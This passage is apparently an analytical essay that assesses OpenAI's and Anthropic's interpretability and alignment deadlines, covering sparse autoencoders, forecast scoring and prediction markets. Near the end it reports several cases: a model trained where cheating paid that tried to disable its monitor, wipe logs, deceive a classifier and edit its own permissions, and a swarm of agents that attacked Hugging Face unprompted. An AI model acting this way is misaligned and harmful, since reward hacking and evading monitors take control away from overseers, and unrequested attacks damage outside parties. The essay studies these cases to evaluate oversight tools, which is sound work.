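In the numerator, the first "stop" contributes 9 × 8 = 72, the second contributes −1 × 8 = −8, and each of the eight other words contributes −1 × −2 = 2, for a total of 80. The denominator is √(90 × 160) = 120. The explanation's score is 80/120, or about 0.67.

That score seems fair for an explanation that is half right, but it depends on which passages are chosen. With nine passages like the first and only one like the second, the same explanation scores about 0.94. This problem arose in the real study because neurons fire so rarely that random text contains few activations to test against. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages chosen because the neuron fired strongly in them. Such a mixture may not include a bus stop at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later confirmed in *Scaling and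 evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that the overly broad "stop" explanation had received a high score, and warned that this kind of error gets worse as features become more specific.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues tested this with a second score, which measures how much the model's output changes when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. They mostly relied on correlation because the second score took a lot of compute.

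Even with these allowances, the results were poor. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. (Cammarata's figure of 1.7 percent for the same project uses a more generous measure.) In a summary with the same title as the paper, OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then checked GPT-4's most confident explanations. They found high error rates even among these, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

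Bills and colleagues got much better scores when they explained directions in the model's activity instead of single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In one layer, this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718. But a procedure that searches for easily explained directions will tend to find them even if the model makes little use of them.

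OpenAI argued that the approach would improve along with AI, because more capable models write better explanations. They did, though Atkinson and Feucht note that the improvement was slow and report that scores fell steeply as the model under study got larger. For the plan to work, the explaining models had to improve faster than the models under study became harder to explain, and the evidence from 2023 did not favour that. OpenAI eventually wanted to use interpretability to detect safety problems in its largest models, but said there was "still [...] a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

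The basic idea has held up better than those first results. The AI-written descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested in 2026 did far better, but the test was easier, since it only required telling passages that made a neuron fire from random ones. A description such as "the word 'stop'" would pass nearly every time, because few random passages contain the word.

### A tenth of the compute

OpenAI's superalignment team also moved from studying neurons to training sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity at a single point five-sixths of the way through its layers. They dropped the usual penalty on feature strengths and instead kept the k strongest features on each token, setting the rest to zero. With this and some changes to the training, 7 percent of the features were dead, compared with about 65 percent in Anthropic's largest autoencoder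 from the same spring.

To test how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder's features captured, OpenAI's researchers replaced the model's activity at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activity to zero. Zeroing damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Both figures are correct, and a company that had promised "95 percent fidelity" without naming the measure could have declared success with an autoencoder that reduced GPT-4 to the performance of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This loss matters a great deal for validation, because an overseer most needs to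 inspect the abilities that separate a strong model from a weaker one.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, which presented the work to a general audience on June 6, 2024, added that many features were hard to interpret and that researchers had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. A full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. Interpretability was one of the two planned checks on the automated researcher. Eleven months into the four years, OpenAI hoped it would "one day" give strong assurances about how powerful models behave, but gave no date.

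### The team and its computing power

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

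Other people continued alignment research at OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that John Schulman, a co-founder, would become the scientific lead for this work. But according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Schulman had left by August, as had Steven Bills and Jeffrey Wu, two of the main people behind the neuron study. Goldman also quotes an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

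OpenAI's promise of compute was vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large final allocation. The pledge was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would be only 2 percent of it.

That summer, US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI still planned to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). NDTV reports that OpenAI said it would uphold the promise over multiple years. On August 1, 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

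The original wording partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not promise all of the compute to one team. It did, however, promise the compute to superintelligence alignment, which it explicitly distinguished from its existing work on making current products safe. A pledge that counts all safety work is much easier to keep. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept either pledge without spending figures that only the company has.

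OpenAI does not seem to have restated, moved or formally dropped the deadline itself.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after the team was gone. In June 2025 its researchers studied models that had learned to give bad advice on one narrow subject and then misbehaved on many others. Using a sparse autoencoder, they traced much of this to a "toxic persona" feature, and turning the feature up or down changed how much the model misbehaved. In November 2025 they trained small models with most of the connections forced to zero, which made the circuits for some simple tasks small enough to read. The first study explained a known fault in a capable model and the second made weaker models easier to understand, but neither provides a way to certify an automated researcher.

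OpenAI came to rely on monitoring its strongest models' written reasoning to check them. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, calls this the company's "primary bet". He says OpenAI avoids training models on how their reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But the company's own tests show that it can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because models have become much more capable without reasoning in writing. Pachocki therefore wants to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. This would again use evidence from inside the model, but training a monitor is a more modest goal than explaining the model.

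OpenAI's dated goals now concern automating AI research. The Decoder reports that Pachocki's roadmap calls for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met on September 6, by the company's own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that would also set its own research questions.

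The March 2028 goal concerns what AI can do, and OpenAI could meet it without knowing how to align the automated researcher it builds. The 2023 plan also depended on an automated researcher, and OpenAI says the new one could work on alignment too. But the 2023 deadline was for solving alignment, with the researcher as a means to that end. OpenAI now has a deadline for building the researcher and none for solving alignment. If it meets the new goal exactly on time, the researcher will arrive eight months after the date by which the earlier one was supposed to have helped solve alignment.

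As of December 5, 2026, the deadline is seven months away, so OpenAI has not yet missed it. AI agents already do a large amount of work at OpenAI, which makes a late breakthrough harder to rule out than it once was. But the company says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself while staying aligned. OpenAI's own test was to convince the research community that the problem is solved, but its chief scientist, Pachocki, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

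## Predictions that carried odds, from Stephen Casper and from betting markets

OpenAI gave no odds of meeting its deadline, but Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who has long criticised the field for testing its methods too loosely, gave a probability for each of his predictions. On May 5, 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. The paper, in which Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

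Casper was testing whether sparse autoencoders would do a useful task better than simpler methods. He was nearly sure that the paper would show sensible-looking features and striking demonstrations, because earlier papers had. But such demonstrations give an engineer with a faulty model no reason to choose a sparse autoencoder over a simpler method. Most of his other predictions therefore named a method that sparse autoencoders would have to outperform.

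A sparse autoencoder could be used to detect anomalies, for example. It may rebuild a model's internal activity poorly when the model is in an unusual state, such as when responding to a jailbreak, so a large reconstruction error could serve as an alarm. But an ordinary autoencoder, with no sparsity and no readable features, might raise the same alarm, in which case the features would have added nothing. Similarly, Casper wanted any fine-tuning done through the autoencoder to beat LoRA, a standard low-compute method that trains a small set of extra weights.

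He also proposed "passive scoping". If engineers run a model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the model's real activity, the model may lose abilities that it never used on the autoencoder's training text. This loss is normally a defect, but here it might remove a dangerous ability that nobody knew about. Casper pointed out that neither passive scoping nor the fine-tuning would really count as interpretability, even if it worked.

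A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, copied the whole list into the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The outcomes below are Casper's own judgments.

| Prediction about the paper | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check by eye whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
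| Experiments turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Passive scoping | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
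| Detecting anomalies without any training on examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to behave well while its features are disturbed | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen to suit the method | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

### Scoring the forecaster and scoring the paper

The last column is used to calculate the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. For a forecast with probability p, the penalty is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Casper gave the useful demonstration an 80 percent chance and it happened, so the penalty is (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. He gave the fix for a harmful behaviour a 25 percent chance and it didn't happen, so the penalty is (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. The Brier score is the average penalty. A perfect score is 0, and someone who gives every event a 50 percent chance scores 0.25.

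Because the error is squared, forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 25 percent chance, and reports 25 percent, expects a penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. Reporting either 0 or 50 percent would raise the expected penalty to 0.25.

Casper's ten penalties add up to 0.2226, which gives a very good Brier score of about 0.022. As he noted, everything he put above 50 percent happened and nothing he put below it did. But he chose the questions himself, several of them were easy, and a Brier score means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions.

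Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each predicted thing it did and took away p points for each it didn't do, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total, −0.74, is the number of things that happened, 3, minus the sum of his probabilities, 3.74. It measures how the paper did against his expectations, not how accurate his forecasts were, and he didn't report a Brier score. Someone who had given all ten predictions 30 percent would have scored the paper at zero, but their own Brier score would have been 0.21, more than nine times as bad as Casper's.

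Casper concluded from the −0.74 that the paper had underperformed his expectations. It did, but not by enough to mean much. If the predictions were independent, his odds implied about a 33 percent chance that none of the seven unlikely things would happen, and the combination of outcomes that occurred was the most likely of all 1,024, at about 25 percent. The predictions probably weren't independent, since a team that doesn't compare its method with rivals will fail several of them together, which makes it even more likely that none of the seven would happen.

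### One person wrote, scored and interpreted the list

The prediction about fixing a harmful behaviour shows how much depended on Casper's judgment. His original wording required Anthropic to find such a behaviour and fix it by hand. He added that the fix would have to compete with screening the training data "in order to be useful". When he scored the list, he described the prediction as *competitively* finding and removing a harmful behaviour, which made his remark about usefulness part of the test.

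A lenient judge could have counted one of Anthropic's experiments as fixing a harmful behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, describes it in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024). When a user asked Claude to forget something, Claude normally pretended to, which was mildly dishonest. The researchers corrected this by turning up a feature for openness and honesty. Counting this experiment would raise the paper's grade from −0.74 to +0.26, which means it would exceed Casper's expectations instead of falling short of them. His Brier score would worsen to 0.072.

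Casper's strict reading is defensible, because Anthropic did not show that its fix was better than any other. But whether a forecast counts as a success or a failure should not depend on one judgment by the person who made it. An independent judge with written criteria would have helped, as would odds from a second forecaster who had a higher opinion of the method.

Casper's interpretation went further than the scores could support. He wrote that he was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", the use of safety as publicity, explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. The experiments missing from a paper are weak evidence about why its researchers wrote it. Mowshowitz was confident that Anthropic's researchers were mainly trying to make real progress on safety, though he acknowledged that the company might still oversell the results.

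### The replies

Mowshowitz called Casper's standard unreasonable. He argued that Anthropic had asked whether the technique worked on a large model and what it could do, while Casper was asking whether it beat the alternatives, and that it made no sense to hold back the paper until both questions were answered. A commenter on *EIS XIII* added that independent researchers could run some of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. This is a good argument for publishing when Anthropic did, but a weaker excuse for leaving out comparisons, since only Anthropic could run them on Claude.

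Another commenter asked why steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning features up or down, didn't count as a practical task. Casper objected that the researchers had picked their edits after seeing which features they had, whereas a fair test would start from a list of edits fixed beforehand. They also hadn't compared steering with other ways of changing a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard to design, since a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute before anyone can make the first edit. Mowshowitz saw this as part of the attraction, because a developer trains the autoencoder once and can then look for anything, including things nobody had thought of.

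A third commenter examined the feature for AI causing catastrophic harm and found that some passages that barely activated it were plainly about AI risk. If the feature were used as an alarm, a threshold high enough to ignore unrelated text would miss these passages, so the only sensible threshold might be zero.

The angriest part of the discussion was about publicity. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box, and a letter to President Biden made the same claim. Casper thought how Anthropic presented its work had contributed to this. Commenters replied that Anthropic had never said anything like this, and blamed the investors. One noted that two people connected with the letter to Biden later admitted the claim was false. Casper accepted most of this, but still thought a sentence like "Sparse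 autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" made the misunderstanding easier.

### A year later

In May 2024 Mowshowitz expected most of the missing achievements to happen within a year. The Manifold question was about a slightly different prediction, that at least eight of the ten would have happened publicly by May 26, 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three had already happened, so the prediction required five of the other seven.

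On Manifold, the price of a bet works as a probability. At 16 percent, a share that pays 100 if the answer is yes costs 16, so anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy. The question on Casper's list stood at 16 percent at one point before it closed, and it resolved to no on June 2, 2025. It had only 18 traders. The person who ran it presumed the answer was no and invited anyone who disagreed to make a case. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had an obvious success to point to. It doesn't quite refute Mowshowitz, since four of the seven would have counted as "most".

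The comparisons researchers ran mostly supported Casper's doubts. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks. Ordinary probes detected them nearly perfectly, even in kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data. A probe limited to one sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit even its training examples, which took about 20 features to fit.

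An interpretability tool other than a sparse autoencoder has more recently passed the kind of test Casper wanted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. AI agents given this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Casper's predictions were about sparse autoencoders, so this result doesn't fulfill any of them, but it weakens the broader conclusion that looking inside models can't compete with other methods.

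Casper tried again in October 2024, with eight predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. This time he required the method to be competitive with appropriate alternatives, which removed the ambiguity in the first list. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile test, because a team with one good result would publish it without waiting for more, so the outcome depended on how researchers divided their work into papers. He recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date. Casper agreed this was a fair point and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well.

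### A pattern nobody knew in 2006

The largest of these Manifold questions concerns scientific discovery rather than usefulness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote it and will judge it. *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* is about patterns inside a large language model whose meaning "would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006". Manifold gives the closing date only as 2027, but a finding must come by the end of 2026 to count.

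Yudkowsky started from an experiment on the language model GPT-J. Researchers found where it stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and edited its weights there so that it placed the tower in Rome. Yudkowsky wasn't impressed by this kind of finding, because programmers in the early decades of AI could have written the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). The edited model could also explain how to get from Berlin to the tower as if it were in Rome, and nobody knew how it did that.

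His terms exclude anything else that was familiar by 2006. They rule out map coordinates inside a language model, standard statistical methods such as linear regression, and learning algorithms borrowed from biology. He wants an insight into what lets language models do so much more than older programs could. The circuit that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin would clearly fail, since a very old-fashioned database could look up a city's state and then the state's capital.

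Traders have proposed several candidates in the comments:

- *Binding.* To keep track of who lives where, a language model attaches matching markers to a person and a city. A critic answered that early AI already did this with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris).
- *A new optimization method.* Researchers reverse-engineered an algorithm that linear transformers, a simplified kind of network, had worked out in training. They called it novel. But it combines momentum with rescaling for noise, and momentum is an old idea.
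- *Word vectors and scaling laws.* Word vectors represent a word's meaning through its relations to other words, an idea that linguists had well before 2006. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, so they aren't patterns inside a model.

The main dispute in the binding example is whether the form of a representation matters or only what it represents. The function is old, but the markers lie in a continuous space where distance reflects how easily the model can tell them apart, and that way of doing it may be new. The finding has a chance only if form matters too. Yudkowsky's wording refers to the "semantic pattern and nature" of a finding, which leaves room for either view.

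Another trader made the more basic objection that everything in a language model might consist of about a dozen components people already understood in 2006, with only their arrangement being new. Even the arrangement might consist of familiar arrangements. Explaining something usually means describing it in terms one already has, so a successful explanation could always make the pattern look old. According to the comments, a new concept of what it means to intervene on a cause would count if researchers got it from studying language models, but extracting better causal knowledge in a known format would not.

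When a trader asked for an example of a behaviour whose explanation would settle the question, Yudkowsky offered "Being able to talk like a person." The trader, who wanted to know what research to do, asked for something narrower. The request was fair, because explaining conversation would mean explaining much of the model.

A more recent finding probably fails as well. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that models have a small, privileged set of internal representations that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The question is about ideas that were unfamiliar in 2006, but psychologists proposed the global workspace as a theory of the human mind in the 1980s.

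The odds on Manifold have been low, at 26 percent with 789 traders and 11 percent with 802. The number of traders normally only grows, so 11 percent is probably the later figure, but neither is from December 2026. Both figures also combine the probability that someone makes a discovery with the probability that Yudkowsky accepts it. Yudkowsky sold his No shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, which removed his stake in the result but did not clarify his criterion.

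A precise criterion doesn't guarantee an informative price either. *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* names three open models, a published evaluation method and a threshold for statistical significance. It had attracted two traders and stood at 50 percent, about the price one would expect if nobody had considered the question.

A "no" answer to Yudkowsky's question would be weak evidence about whether interpretability can check a model's alignment. Lying, sabotage and hiding one's intentions were all familiar in 2006, so the answer could be no even if a tool reliably found them in a model, which would be very useful to an auditor.

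## Anthropic's aim of detecting most model problems by 2027

In April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". He didn't explain how anyone would know that Anthropic had reached it.

The sentence comes from a list of ways to speed up interpretability research. Amodei was urging scientists to join the field and other AI companies to spend more on it, and he said success was more likely if the whole scientific community took part. The wording is partly excusable, since a test protocol would be out of place in a recruiting appeal.

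### A race that interpretability might lose

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He thought partial progress would still help, since each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

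The forecast and the long-run hope in the same essay describe something very close to the 2027 aim.

| Statement | Result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | By 2027 |
| Forecast, on which Amodei "would bet strongly" | A true "MRI for AI": a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI | Within 5 to 10 years, so by some point between April 2030 and April 2035 |
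| Long-run aspiration | A "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues | No date |

If very powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the MRI in 2030 or later, the MRI would come years too late. Amodei hoped that controls on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time to get interpretability ready. But even if powerful AI came at the end of 2027 and everyone then waited two years, the wait would end a few months before the five-year mark. The year 2027 therefore looks more like the date by which people would need the MRI than the date by which researchers expected to finish it, though this is a guess because Amodei didn't say how Anthropic chose the year.

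Anyone who could reliably detect most model problems in 2027 would already have much of what Amodei forecasts for the 2030s. There are a few ways all three statements could still be true.

Amodei may have thought Anthropic would probably miss this target, which would be consistent with his forecast. If "bet strongly" means a 90 percent chance of success within ten years, and the yearly chance of success, p, stays constant until someone succeeds, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9 and p is about 21 percent. The chance of success would then be 32 percent by January 1, 2027, and 46 percent by the end of that year. The real odds were probably lower, since multi-stage research is less likely to succeed in its first years than in later ones.

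Alternatively, the aim may cover weaker models than Amodei's bet, which was about "even very advanced AI". A tool might catch most problems in the models of 2027 but fail on those of 2032. However, Amodei thought the models of 2027 might already be very advanced. If so, a tool that worked on the best of them would be the MRI he bet on, and it would arrive about three years early.

Detecting a problem may also be easier than diagnosing it. A tool that signalled that something was wrong with a model, but not what, could meet the aim without being an MRI. This reading most easily allows all three statements to be true, though Amodei didn't draw the distinction himself.

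### How the aim became a promise

Some press reports turned the aim into a promise to open the black box of AI by 2027. The headline of the AiNews.com story *Anthropic CEO* includes the words "We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027". It changes "we have a goal" to "we must", the ambiguous "by 2027" to the earlier reading, "before 2027", and detecting most problems to understanding the models.

The change from detecting to understanding matters most. A doctor can detect most cases of a disease with a blood test without understanding the disease, let alone the whole body. Judged by the headline, Anthropic would fail even with a working detector, because nobody will understand these models fully by then. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei did hope for an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", but he gave no year for it.

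### What the words leave open

"By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. As of December 5, 2026, Anthropic has 27 days left on the first reading and almost thirteen months on the second, so it has not missed the aim yet. For its red-teaming goal, Anthropic gave an exact target date of January 1, 2027.

"Most" is harder, because nobody knows the total number of problems in a model, and even known ones are hard to count. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments where cheating was possible. When the model couldn't solve a hard mathematical task honestly, it tried to shut down the program monitoring it, wipe the log, trick the classifier reviewing its commands, edit its own permissions, and start a separate session that it believed nobody was watching. An auditor who reported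 only the cheating would have found every problem if all of this counts as one, a willingness to cheat, but only a sixth of them if the cheating and the five evasions count separately.

It is also unclear how often a model must misbehave before the behavior counts as a problem. The model tried to get past its safeguards in 38 percent of sessions under one prompt and 86 percent under a more aggressive one. Before this training, it did so in 0 and 2 percent, respectively. Someone has to decide whether 2 percent under an aggressive prompt is a problem that a detector should have caught.

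Amodei wanted the brain scan to cover lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, as well as the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. If poor arithmetic counts as a "model problem", the total is enormous and has little to do with alignment. Counting problems also gives each one equal weight, so a tool that found nine harmless quirks but missed one plan for sabotage would have detected most problems.

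Judging whether a tool detects problems "reliably" requires knowing both the share of real problems it misses and the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and a tool catches 75 percent of the flawed models but also flags 10 percent of the clean ones. On average, it would raise 7.5 true alarms and 9 false ones, so most of its alarms would be false even though it would detect most problems.

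"Interpretability" could mean the internal evidence alone or an investigation that combines it with behavioural methods. Amodei said he did not mean interpretability to be the only tool for reducing risk, but he also wanted it to work as an independent check, like a hidden exam that a model's training has not prepared it for. This suggests that the internal evidence should be able to reveal a problem by itself, although the auditing exercise he cited doesn't show that it can. Whether probes count as interpretability also matters, since a probe can flag a problem without explaining it.

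Finally, Amodei did not say who would judge whether Anthropic had met its aim. He opposed legally requiring companies to scan their models because the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". For the same reason, Anthropic probably couldn't have written a precise test for its own aim.

### A test with twenty planted flaws

A test like the one in the invented prediction for 2028 could still settle most of these questions. Suppose the outside institute doubles the numbers to twenty models with hidden flaws and twenty clean ones. It would train the clean models on harmless material, so that traces of extra training don't reveal which models are flawed. To avoid favouring flaws that are easy to detect, it would draw them at random from a published list of serious ones, such as lying about test results or sabotaging code.

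The interpretability team could use only the models' internal activity as evidence. The rival team would have the same number of hours but could use only behavioural methods. Graders would compare each team's descriptions with the planted flaws without knowing which team had written which description.

Suppose the interpretability team correctly describes 15 of the 20 flaws. That is 75 percent, but a different draw of twenty flaws would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, which here runs from about 51 to 91 percent. To find the lower end, one asks how poor the method could be and still do this well by luck. If it catches each flaw with probability q, the chance of catching at least 15 is

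Σ C(20, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 15 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws out of 20. This chance is 2.1 percent if q is 50 percent, and it reaches the conventional cut-off of 2.5 percent when q is about 51 percent. The upper end is the value of q at which the chance of catching 15 or fewer has fallen to 2.5 percent.

So 15 out of 20 barely supports "most". With 14, the interval would start at about 46 percent, and the team could not rule out that the method misses more than half of such flaws. If "reliably" means catching nine flaws in ten, a score of 15 is just compatible with that rate but doesn't establish it. Even a perfect score would only show that the true rate is probably above 83 percent. A score of 75 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 65 to 83 percent, but the test would require a hundred flawed models.

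Similarly, even if the team raises no false alarms on the twenty clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17 percent. In the earlier example, a rate of 10 percent was enough to make most alarms false.

Twenty flaws are also too few to show that interpretability was needed. Suppose both teams find 10 of them, the interpretability team alone finds 5, the behavioural team alone finds 2, and neither finds the other 3. Only the seven flaws that exactly one team found help compare the teams. If the teams were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2, in either direction, would occur 45 percent of the time, as with seven tosses of a fair coin.

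Researchers can try to estimate the total number of flaws in a real model the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. In the example, the interpretability team found 10 of the behavioural team's 12 flaws, or 83 percent. If the 15 flaws it found in total are also 83 percent of all flaws, then there are 15 / 0.83, or about 18. The two teams found 17 different flaws between them, so by this estimate only one is missing.

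The true number missing is three, which we know only because the institute planted twenty flaws. The method assumes that the teams' successes are independent, but flaws that are easy for one team to find are often easy for the other. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The error could be much worse with a model that actively hides its flaws, because neither team would find the best-hidden ones.

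These intervals don't account for differences between planted and natural flaws, so testing even a thousand models won't help if the list of flaws leaves out the kind that ordinary training produces. The cheating model, which Anthropic didn't train directly to attack a monitor, is a useful intermediate case. Vonk (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the company trained a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes, and by the end 40 percent of its attempts involved some form of cheating. A test that included flaws produced this way would be more convincing than one with only scripted flaws.

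A check can become less reliable even if developers never train against it directly. In a footnote, Amodei warned developers not to use such a check too often to guide changes to training. If they scan a model, retrain it when the scan finds a flaw, and repeat this until the scan finds none, they are selecting for flaws that the scan can't detect. A tool that caught 15 of 20 flaws in models that hadn't been retrained this way could then catch far fewer in the model a company releases.

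### What Amodei has said since

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reported continued progress at looking inside Claude. The reader's notes *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quote him as saying that researchers had made "a great deal of progress" and could identify tens of millions of features. He had already put the number at over 30 million in April 2025. Neither number measures the share of model problems that researchers can detect.

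Amodei's estimate of when powerful AI would arrive became firmer. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considered it likely if scaling continued for only another year or two, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This is slightly later than his earlier "as soon as 2026 or 2027", but that phrase described how soon powerful AI could arrive rather than when it probably would.

Amodei had long doubted that companies could slow down to give safety research more time. In 2025 he compared resisting the market to trying to stop a freight train with your toe. In January 2026, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible. He changed his position on September 12, 2026, when he called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more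 slowly. He argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In 2025 Amodei had written that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. He says two developments changed his mind, neither of which came from interpretability. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Vonk writes that investigators counted about 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

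According to Ball, Amodei says in the September essay that four areas would benefit from extra time: interpretability, alignment, testing and evaluation, and "operational excellence", which includes monitoring and keeping training environments free of loopholes. Vonk reports that Amodei compares interpretability to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain, but concedes that the methods don't always give a clear answer and that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Amodei estimates that this could improve a great deal in one to two years with a focused effort.

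Neither Vonk's nor Ball's account of this passage mentions the 2027 aim, and nothing in them suggests that Amodei withdrew it. The estimate Vonk reports describes a much smaller achievement than that aim, since understanding could improve tenfold from 1 percent and still cover only a tenth of the model. It also depends on a focused effort and covers September 2027 to September 2028, which only partly overlaps with the original date. The aim could in principle still succeed, because detecting a problem doesn't require understanding the whole model. But Amodei doesn't sound as if he expects to detect most problems reliably within months.

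In late November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing". He proposes five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, but does not mention interpretability in any of them. Days later, Lindsey described how Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities towards safety work with nearer-term effects.

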